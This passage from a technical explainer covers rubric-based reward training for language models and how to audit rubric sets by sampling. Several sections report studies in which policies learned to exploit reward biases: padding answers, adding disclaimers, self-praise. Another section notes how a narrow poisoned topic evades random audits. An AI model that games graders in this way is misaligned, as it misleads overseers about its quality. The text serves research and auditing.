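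How soon a shared bias starts to affect the policy depends heavily on chance, because the policy must first produce a response with the rewarded feature. If 2% of responses end with a reminder, about 28% of groups of 16 will contain at least one. If only 0.1% do, fewer than 2% of groups will. A reward for something the policy almost never writes can go undiscovered for a long time, while a reward for something it already writes occasionally, such as a caution, will start to affect training almost at once.

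### A rubric set that mostly rewards inclusion

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a bias across a whole rubric set accompanies a change in the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 12,519 medical prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In the run described here, the training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that agreed on 92% of verdicts with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

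The researchers then had the panel compare the trained policy with the base model (the same model before this training) on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel preferred the trained policy when it used the rubrics and the base model when it did not.

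The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities without seeing the rubrics. The last column shows the results of repeating the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
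| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

To find out why, the team had a model classify all 12,956 criteria in 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which a response meets by avoiding an error or unwanted feature, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

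| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
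| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, as the policy learned to include the text the rubrics rewarded. But the panel, which didn't see the rubrics, rated the trained policy's safety slightly lower than the base model's.

About half of the total weight is for stating a specific fact, which would include a criterion asking for 150 mEq of bicarbonate, so the 90.2% isn't all reward for padding. The trained policy did state more of the required facts, but the rubrics mostly left out penalties for anything else a response might add. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance arises because a generator can list what belongs in an answer, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a smaller imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based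 ones.

Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. When the team compared responses to the same prompt across checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53). For absence-based criteria, the correlation with length was almost zero. Responses that met more presence-based criteria also tended to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The trained policy seems to make more mistakes partly because its responses are longer.

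Mahmoud and colleagues state that these links are correlational. Training on a rebalanced set would test their explanation, but they leave that to future work. They ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The HealthBench comparison is weaker support than it looks, because the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain why the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. Both results come from the same policy, trained on the same RubricHub rubrics, and the judges who rated quality saw no rubrics. The team notes that the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but a difference in the prompts is a likelier reason.

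The rubric-free judges weren't entirely neutral either. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most patients would probably agree with that standard, but it disadvantages a policy that has learned to write long lists.

### Is the fault in the criteria or in adding them up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to a different cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with a weighted average as the reward, and scored the trained model in two ways. Coverage, the figure most studies publish, is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate group of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral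 clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In separate runs, most of the decline in appropriateness happened in the first 50 of 300 training steps. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The team's explanation starts from price. In a weighted average, a criterion is worth the same however hard it is to meet, so the policy gains most cheaply from the easy ones. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the base model's answers to 300 cases and scoring them again:

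| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Rewording it without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Naming a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommending a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Deleting the most important advice | −0.9 |

An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, gain an undiscussed medical term and come out more than six points ahead.

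The team then kept every criterion's wording and changed only how the criteria were combined. When a group of criteria earned credit only if a response met all of them, appropriateness ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the judge gave one overall score for the whole list, as in implicit aggregation, appropriateness reached 36.7. Shortening answers by 42% barely helped (27.1), and reweighting the criteria did not help (25.3).

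This result, from three training runs per method, is good evidence that the weighted average causes some of the damage, but it doesn't rule out problems with the criteria. The untrained model scored 54.1, so the best alternative recovered less than 40% of the loss. The paper's own method, which also rewrites the criteria and adds conditions that cancel credit, ended at 36.8. Much of the remaining gap could come from the content of the criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues suspect, so a reviewer has reason to check both the criteria and how their scores are combined.

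The harm also varies by subject. In one comparison, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained policy's writing. In science, one such judge preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and another 90.3%, so relying on a single rubric-free judge can be badly misleading.

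Other studies found no reversal. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges who saw a reference answer but no rubric scored policies trained with rubric rewards higher than comparable ones trained without them. The gains were small, such as a rise from 0.743 to 0.755 in average answer quality. *RubricArmor* reports that rubrics from every generation method it tested raised policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Rubric training can therefore improve answers by standards other than the rubric. Its clearest failure was on medical advice, where a good answer often leaves things out.

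### Planting a known bias

In these experiments, nobody knew in advance which biases the reward contained. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their set-up, called CHERRL, one judge scores a response against its rubric and a second judge looks only for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is the first score plus a 0.5 bonus if the feature is present. Because the team records the two parts separately, it can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus while doing worse on the task.

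In one experiment, researchers planted four biases, one at a time, favouring particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a specific format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO under each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias.

The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature appeared more often in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Test scores for the VerInstruct runs come from IFBench, which tests instruction following, and scores for the other runs come from HealthBench.

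| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins (step) | Test score | Score without planted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
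| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to accompany good answers. The team suggests that this is because ordinary training reinforces the feature along with the good answers. The result comes from only six runs, but it suggests that in the reminder example a policy would probably discover a reward for cautions early, since careful medical answers often include one.

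The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on VerInstruct or for the format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's answers and that longer training might have produced them. That would fit the simple model of pressure, in which a trait that almost never appears gets almost no reinforcement.

Once exploitation began, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps in every run but one. The exception was the format on VerInstruct, which the base model produced only 66% of the time even when asked directly. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, possibly because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

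The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, so the biased runs on VerInstruct all ended below their starting point. On HealthBench, the runs with biases toward blessings and particular words kept a small part of the gain, so a developer who looked only at the final score might have concluded that training had worked. Arena-Hard was even more misleading, because the VerInstruct policy with the self-praise bias scored 10.5 there, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias.

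CHERRL shows that a bias in the reward can cause a policy to adopt a habit, which the RubricHub studies could only suggest. It provides less evidence about how strong the bias has to be, because the bonus applied to every prompt and the smallest one tested was 0.3, more than three times the 0.09 in the reminder example. Nobody has tested whether a bias of 0.09 in 30% of prompts would spread as fast.

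### Judges that favour their own answers

Judges also have biases that nobody planted. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether judges are more lenient towards their own answers when they grade against a rubric. Twelve models both answered and judged, on two benchmarks where a program can determine the right verdict. For each judge, the researchers measured how often it passed a criterion that its own answer had failed, then divided this by the same rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

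On IFEval's format rules, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, most judges clearly favoured their own code. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 even though 97% of its verdicts were correct, so its error rate on other models' code must be small. A judge can be very accurate overall and still make most of its errors in one direction.

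HealthBench has no program to determine the correct verdicts, so the team compared each judge with a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 again favoured its own answers, with a ratio of 1.54, but five judges were harsher on their own answers than on others'. The bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and also stronger on criteria that penalise something. Having several judges vote reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

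Other results conflict on whether judges favour their own answers when they grade with a rubric. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked anonymous answers to medical questions and placed their own 1.22 positions closer to the top with a rubric and 1.26 without one. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of favouritism. When GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers and their own against a rubric, the average scores for the two models' answers differed by only about 0.01. The paper tested one model per family and doesn't claim to rule out the bias elsewhere.

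In GRPO, the same policy writes every response in a group. If a judge added 0.05 to the score of every response from a related model, subtracting the group's mean reward would remove the bonus. The bias can affect training only through features that vary between the responses, such as phrasing that resembles the judge's own. A policy could then drift toward the judge's style, though none of these self-preference studies trained a policy to test this. Evaluation lacks this correction, so if the judge that supplied the rewards, or a closely related model, also compares the finished policy with a rival's model, its favouritism affects the result directly.

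### How a biased judge differs from a biased generator

Whether a wrong 0.09 came from a criterion or from the judge's reading of it matters a lot to a reviewer, but GRPO can't distinguish the two because it receives only one number per response.

A generator's bias is in the rubrics' text, so a person can read it and a script can count it across the whole set. It affects only the prompts whose rubrics contain it. Changing the judge doesn't remove it, because any competent judge will give credit for a disclaimer if the criterion asks for one. That is why Mahmoud and colleagues' panel still preferred the trained policy when the panel used the rubrics. In their experiments, training with a more accurate judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it.

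A judge's bias doesn't appear in the rubrics, so someone could read all 20,000 and find nothing wrong while the judge adds credit for confident phrasing on every prompt. Comparing its verdicts with another judge's on the same responses can reveal the bias, if the second judge doesn't share it.

A rubric generator can also amplify the judge's biases by writing many vague criteria. A criterion such as "Explains the risks appropriately" leaves the judge to determine what counts as appropriate. More specific wording reduces the effect of those biases without changing the judge.

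*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge on a set of human preferences and varied the model that wrote the rubrics. The judge agreed with people 75.9% of the time without a rubric, 77.5% with rubrics from a small Qwen model, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 79.2% with its own. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* concludes that the gain comes mainly from having a rubric, not from biases that the generator and judge share. The figures only partly support this, since the judge's own rubrics raised agreement about twice as much as the small model's did. Gemini may write better rubrics, or it may be better at applying rubrics that fit its own habits.

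Agreement rates like these can also miss important changes. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edited rubrics can pass benchmark checks and still shift the behaviour of models trained on the resulting judgements.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to train a policy on rubrics from a deliberately biased per-prompt generator. CHERRL planted its biases in the judging. The RubricHub studies used rubrics with a naturally occurring bias and didn't train on a version without it. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on rubrics from six generators, but they compared overall HealthBench scores and didn't test whether each policy had picked up its generator's tendencies.

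The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A team could make four versions of one rubric set, with the reminder criterion added to 0%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the rubrics, and train several policies on each version with the same judge. It would then count how often each policy ends with a reminder on new prompts, including subjects where no rubric had asked for one. Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs took about a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, so three runs for each of the four versions would take about 18 days on the same hardware. Reviewers could then see how common a bias must be in a rubric set before the policy picks it up, which they currently don't know.

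## Checking a random sample of rubrics

A reviewer can estimate how common a defect is in a rubric set by reading a few hundred rubrics. If careful readers find nothing wrong with 299 rubrics drawn at random, the share of defective rubrics in the set is probably below 1%, and this bound is almost the same for a set of 130,000 rubrics as for one of 20,000. Random sampling works well for isolated defects but badly for a bias shared by rubrics on a single topic, unless the reviewer changes how the sample is drawn.

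The statistics come from acceptance sampling, a manufacturing technique the US military used to judge deliveries of equipment by inspecting part of each batch. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied it to human-labelled training data in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, with an expert marking a sample of the labels as right or wrong. An expert can check a sample of rubrics the same way.

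### Defining a defect and choosing what to draw

Readers need a written definition of a defect before they start, because the defect rate depends heavily on it. The Google reviewers changed 88% of the drafts they read, but only 18% contained factual errors. For rubrics that supply a reward, a sensible test is whether the fault could make a worse answer outscore a better one. A wrong dose or a missing essential criterion would usually count as a defect, but a clumsy phrase would not. Readers can log minor faults separately and set a separate limit for them.

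The auditor then has to choose whether to sample whole rubrics or single criteria. The sampling formulas assume independent units, but criteria from the same rubric share a prompt, a reference answer and one run of the generator, so their errors tend to occur together. For images with marked objects, Klie and colleagues recommend sampling whole images, not single objects. The international standard for inspecting plant shipments, IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), likewise calls for independent units. Sampling whole rubrics also lets the auditor look for criteria the generator left out, which a sample of single criteria cannot include.

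The choice of unit makes a large difference in the check reported in *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to judge which researchers are qualified to review a scientific paper, using a machine-written rubric of three to six areas of expertise for each paper. They drew 100 of the 1,497 training rubrics at random, which contained 405 criteria. Five computer science students judged each criterion independently, and the majority rejected 42 (10.4%).

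If the 405 criteria were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate would run from about 8% to 14%. If errors cluster so strongly that each rubric amounts to one observation, the interval widens to between 6% and 18%. The share of defective rubrics is much less certain, because the paper reports only the number of rejected criteria. A rubric has at most six criteria, so the 42 rejected ones could come from as few as seven rubrics or as many as 42, which means that between 7% and 42% of the sampled rubrics contained a rejected criterion. The students also judged only the criteria they were shown, so their votes couldn't show whether a rubric omitted an important area of expertise.

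### Drawing at random and reading in pairs

A random draw gives every rubric the same chance of selection. Someone numbers the rubrics, freezes the set and picks a sample with a random number generator, recording the seed (the starting value) so that others can repeat the draw. The seed should be chosen after the freeze, because anyone who knows which rubrics the readers will see could improve those beforehand.

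The first few hundred rows of a file are not a random sample. Rows often sit in the order in which somebody merged the source datasets, so the first 300 could all be chemistry questions. Under the plant inspection standard, samples that inspectors choose for convenience or on suspicion may reveal a pest, but they support no statistical conclusion about the rest of the shipment. Klie and colleagues similarly warn that software that searches for likely errors is useful for finding them but gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

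Two people should read each sampled rubric without seeing each other's notes, and a third should settle their disagreements. Readers can agree and still be wrong. Klie and colleagues point out that widely used datasets contain many errors despite high agreement among the people who labelled them. Two physicians who learned the same outdated dose will both approve it, so readers need the reference answer and a source to check it against.

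A fixed number of readings is more likely to turn up a rare defect if each rubric is read once rather than twice. Suppose 1% of rubrics are defective, each reader notices 65% of the defects they read, and the budget allows 600 readings. Reading 600 rubrics once each gives a 98% chance of finding at least one defect. Having two people read the same 300 rubrics gives a 93% chance, if they miss defects independently. A second reading still helps filter out false alarms and gives a rough estimate of how much readers miss. If one reader finds ten real defects and the other independently finds six of those ten, the second reader's sensitivity is about 60%. This estimate is probably too high, because both readers tend to find the same easy defects.

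### How many rubrics to read

Let *p* be the share of rubrics in the set that are defective. A randomly drawn rubric is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one defective rubric is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The last column of the table uses the 17.7 minutes per rubric from the clinical study.

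| Defect rate | Rubrics to read, very large set | Rubrics to read, set of 20,000 | Time for one reader, very large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 | 17 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 296 | 88 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 2,780 | 880 hours |

The size of the set matters little because the chance that any one draw is defective depends on the defect rate, not on the number of rubrics. It matters slightly because nobody reads the same rubric twice, so each sound rubric removed raises the share of defects among the rest. Removing 299 rubrics from 20,000 hardly changes that share. Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the simple formula is adequate while the sample is less than a tenth of the set. A sample of 2,995 is 15% of 20,000, and at that size the exact calculation, which uses the hypergeometric distribution, saves about 200 readings.

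Plant inspectors use the same arithmetic. Tables from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) show that a sample of 20 from a lot of 1,000 will detect a 14% infestation with 95% confidence. The formula gives the same confidence, since 1 − 0.86²⁰ is about 95%.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a team reads *n* rubrics and finds no defects, solving the formula for the defect rate *p* gives the highest rate that could still plausibly have produced this result, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large samples this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small.

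*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can claim only that the complication rate is probably below 3%. Similarly, if a sample of 300 rubrics contains no defects, the defect rate could still be as high as 1%, or 200 defective rubrics in a set of 20,000.

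If the readers find one defective rubric among 300, the upper limit on the defect rate rises from 1% to 1.6%. With two it is 2.1%, and with three, 2.6%. Klie and colleagues advise against the interval that many statistics courses teach, which is the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, because it performs poorly for rates near zero. For a sample with no defects, it gives a defect rate of exactly zero with no margin of error.

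All of these numbers assume that readers notice every defect in the rubrics they read. If they notice only a share *s* of the defects, the probability of finding a defect in a sampled rubric is *p* × *s*, which replaces *p* in the formulas. The plant inspection standard calls *s* the efficacy of detection, warns inspectors not to assume it is 100%, and uses 80% as an example.

| Defect rate | Readers notice every defect | Readers notice 80% | Readers notice 50% |
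|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

If readers find no defects in a sample of *n* rubrics, the upper limit on the defect rate is 3/(*n* × *s*), where *s* is the share of defects they notice. If they notice half, finding none in 300 rubrics only shows that the rate is probably below 2%.

### Measuring what readers miss by planting defects

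A team can measure *s* by planting known defects. Someone other than the readers makes copies of 40 sound rubrics, puts one defect in each copy and mixes the copies into the sample. The readers know that some rubrics contain planted defects, but not how many or which ones. Afterwards the team counts how many planted defects the readers found.

If they found 26 of 40, the estimate of *s* is 65%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 78%. With 100 planted defects and the same success rate, the interval narrows to 55–74%. Using the lower end is safer when calculating the limit. Planting 40 defects adds about 12 hours of reading per person at the clinicians' pace, much less than the 88 hours for the sample itself.

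The planted faults have to resemble real ones. A dose with an extra zero is easier to spot than a deleted criterion, which leaves no trace in the text. Suppose there are 20 faults of each kind, and the readers find 19 of the wrong doses and seven of the deletions. The total is again 26 of 40, or 65%, but the rate is 95% for wrong doses and 35% for deletions. A limit based on the combined rate would be far too optimistic about missing criteria. Defects found in earlier audits are better to plant than invented ones, and the team should report a separate *s* for each type that matters.

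Planting defects also changes how readers behave. With 40 planted defects among 340 rubrics, readers will find a fault in at least one of every eight or nine rubrics on average. People notice rare targets less often than common ones, so the planted defects probably help readers find the real ones too. The measured *s* then applies to this reading but not to an ordinary review, where defects are rare. Someone also needs to check that the altered copies stay out of the training data.

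### Fixing the pass rule before reading

Engineers write a sampling plan as a pair of numbers, (*n*, *c*). The inspector takes *n* items at random and rejects the lot if more than *c* are defective, according to *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Setting *c* to zero rejects many good sets. Any plan can reject a set that is good enough (the producer's risk) or accept one that isn't (the consumer's risk). *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives standard values of 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk. To use them, a developer has to choose two defect rates, one that it would accept and one that it wants to reject.

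Suppose a 1% defect rate is acceptable and a 5% rate is unacceptable. The smallest sample that keeps both risks within the standard values is 132 rubrics, and the set passes if no more than three are defective. The table gives the chance that a set will pass under this plan and under two plans that allow no defects, assuming that readers notice every defect.

| True defect rate | 59 rubrics, none defective | 132 rubrics, at most 3 defective | 299 rubrics, none defective |
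|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | almost 100% | 74% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% | 5% |
| 2% | 30% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | almost 0% |

The strictest plan rejects a quarter of the sets in which only one rubric in 1,000 is defective. That could be right for rubrics about medical doses, but a developer who uses this plan should expect it to reject sets regularly. The middle plan suits a set in which a few isolated errors do little harm.

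The 5% in these calculations is the chance that a bad set passes, but people often misread it as the chance that a passing set is bad. If a generator almost always produces bad sets, most passing sets will be bad ones that got through by chance.

The rule has to be written down before anyone reads the sample, because a team that has just found a defect will be tempted to call it an exception or draw again. If a set with a 1% defect rate gets three attempts at the strictest plan, its chance of passing at least once rises from 5% to 14%. A double sampling plan allows a second sample but sets the limits for both stages in advance. The inspector accepts or rejects the set at once if the first sample is decisive, and otherwise reads a second sample and combines the counts. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can cut the number of readings by up to half compared with estimating the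 error rate to a similar standard. It only determines whether to accept the set, though, so a reviewer who wants to know how many defects remain still needs the estimate.

When an audit fails, the team should fix the generator. If readers find four defects in 132 rubrics and correct only those four, about 600 probably remain in a set of 20,000. After regenerating the set, the team needs to audit a new random sample.

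### What published checks examined

Published audits of training data seldom follow these steps. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the publications with human-labelled data reported an error rate. Of 80 reported rates, 64 came from reading only part of the data. One of these was 6.7%, from a sample of 300, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 10%. The paper recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or all of them if there are fewer, and reporting a confidence interval.

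Three papers that train on machine-written rubrics report that people checked the rubrics. The third column of the table gives the highest defect rate that would still be plausible if readers had checked a random sample of the same size, found no defects, and missed none.

| Team | Rubrics examined | Limit if clean | Where the rubrics came from | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 50 | 5.8% | First 50 rows of a benchmark's easy section | Scores for four qualities, and an overall preference |
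| *MERIT* | 100, with 405 criteria | 3.0% | Random draw from 1,497 training rubrics | 42 criteria rejected |
| Loye and colleagues | 200 | 1.5% | Random draws within three types, from 2,353 training rubrics | Distance between scores from original and revised rubrics |

None of the three teams reported a clean sample, so the limits are the most each check could have shown. The check in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* is the furthest from an audit of the training data. It compared two ways of writing checklists on the first 50 rows of InFoBench, while the team trained on WildChecklists. The comparison helps in choosing a method, but it can't bound the share of bad checklists in the training set, because the prompts are of a different kind and weren't drawn at random.

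Of the three checks, only the one in *MERIT* counts faults in a random sample of the training rubrics. The rejection rate was 10.4%, where a rejection means that most of the students thought the criterion didn't do its intended job. The rate was 9.0% for criteria marked as core in the rubrics and 11.6% for secondary ones.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use software tools safely. People revised the generated rubrics for 200 training tasks, and the team scored the same responses with both versions and compared the results. This measures how much the revisions changed the scores, which a count of defects would not. The revisers corrected criteria that were ambiguous, too permissive, inconsistent or at odds with the task's environment, but the paper doesn't report how many rubrics needed revising.

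### The bias that a random sample misses

Suppose a generator writes 20,000 rubrics, and all 100 of those on drug doses for children wrongly reward the adult dose. They make up 0.5% of the set, so a random sample of 300 has a 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%, chance of containing none of them.

The other outcomes aren't much better. The sample contains exactly one of these rubrics 34% of the time, exactly two 25% of the time, and three or more only 19% of the time. Readers who find one or two wrong doses among 300 rubrics covering all subjects will probably treat them as isolated errors, correct them and move on. The set may well pass under the plan that allows three defects. The errors damage the policy much more than a 0.5% defect rate suggests, because all 100 push it in the same direction.

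Someone trying to bias a rubric set would have good reason to choose a narrow topic. If they altered 20 rubrics on one subject, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74% of the time.

A larger random sample reduces this problem but doesn't help with a bias that no reader would call a defect. In the invented example of the closing reminders, 30% of rubrics reward an unnecessary suggestion to consult a professional. A sample of 300 would include about 90 of these, but readers would flag almost none because each reminder might look like reasonable caution. The required sample grows without limit as the chance of flagging such a rubric approaches zero. To catch the bias, the team has to count how often each kind of criterion appears across rubrics instead of judging them one at a time.

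### Sampling by topic

A low defect rate across all rubrics doesn't guarantee a low rate for each subject, such as children's doses or poetry. Plant inspectors face a similar problem with mixed cargo. The IPPC standard defines a lot as units of a single commodity that are alike in features such as origin, grower and treatment. Inspectors who treat several commodities as one lot for convenience may lose the ability to draw statistical conclusions.

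To sample by topic, the team groups the prompts and draws rubrics at random from each group. Suppose 20,000 rubrics fall into 200 topics of 100 each. A simple random sample of 300 would miss about 44 topics. Drawing two rubrics from every topic covers them all and takes 400 readings, or about 118 hours per reader. If every rubric on children's doses rewards the adult dose, both sampled rubrics will too. If only half do, at least one of the two will about 75% of the time.

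Reading two rubrics per topic isn't enough to establish the topic's defect rate, so a reviewer who finds a serious defect should draw ten more rubrics on the same topic and check them for the same fault. If such faults occurred independently in 1% of rubrics, two or more of the ten would have one only 0.4% of the time. Finding two is strong evidence of a common cause, and the reviewer can then read every rubric on the topic and look for the cause in the reference answers or instructions.

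Rubrics can be grouped for sampling by prompt source or date as well as by topic. Errors from a faulty reference dataset will cluster by prompt source, and errors from a change to the generator will cluster by date. The groups should reflect the inputs that could have gone wrong. Adding a simple random sample of the whole set gives some protection against missing faults that don't match any of the groups. For example, a bias that affects only prompts from pregnant users could be spread thinly over dozens of medical topics.

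The groups needn't get equal attention, but the final estimate has to allow for unequal sampling. Loye and colleagues sorted their training tasks into benign, sensitive and harmful ones and drew 50 of 118, 50 of 235 and 100 of 2,000. The small groups got far more attention than they would have in a simple random sample. It also means that a plain average over the 200 tasks misrepresents the training set. If ten of the 50 benign rubrics were defective and no others were, the sample's defect rate would be 5%, but benign tasks make up only 5% of the training set, so the rate for the whole set would be about 1%. The correct estimate weights each group's rate by its share of the set:

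$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here *N* is the number of rubrics in the set, *N*ₕ the number in group *h*, and *p̂*ₕ the defect rate in the sample from that group. When Loye and colleagues averaged their score differences, they weighted each group by its share of the sample, which gave harmful tasks a weight of 50% instead of 85%, so their overall figure describes the validation sample and not the training data.

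The total size of a group also matters when the group is small. If people had read the 50 benign rubrics in the sample and found no defects, they could have been 95% confident that at most five of the 118 (4.2%) were defective. For the same sample from a very large set, the limit would have been 5.8%.

### Comparing two versions of a generator

Sampling can also reveal whether a change to the generator's instructions, or an update by the company that runs the model, has changed what the rubrics reward. Suppose 10% of the old version's rubrics ask for a safety disclaimer and the team wants to know if the new version asks more often. The number of rubrics it needs from each version is roughly

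$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new shares. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the result is about 680.

| Change in the share of rubrics | Rubrics needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
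| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 10% to 30% | 60 |

A team that checked 300 rubrics from each version would miss the rise from 10% to 15% more than half the time. In a set of 20,000 rubrics, that rise would put the criterion in another 1,000.

Running both versions on the same prompts usually reduces the work, because differences between prompts no longer add noise to the comparison. If 8% of prompts gain the criterion and 3% lose it, the share again rises by five points, but about 340 prompts are enough to detect it. The readers shouldn't know which version wrote which rubric.

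The team should also decide in advance which kinds of criteria to compare. If it tests 20 kinds at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. An unexpected difference is worth checking on a fresh sample before anyone rewrites the instructions.

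## Measuring what the whole set rewards

A model can count how often each kind of criterion appears in all 20,000 rubrics. This exposes patterns that people reading only a sample would miss, such as the needless reminders to consult a professional. Automated audits can also measure how much reward a trait earns and where one generator's rubrics differ from another's. People still have to check the model's work and decide whether a pattern is a mistake.

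### Adding up the weight of each type of criterion

In the simplest audit, a model assigns each criterion a type from a short list. A script then adds up the weights of the criteria in each type, using the weights the training code applies, and divides by the total weight.

Mahmoud and colleagues did this for the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench and for RubricHub's medical rubrics, where they found the 90.2% share of presence-based criteria. The table gives each type's share of the weight.

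| Type of criterion | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| Other | 1.1% | 1.4% |

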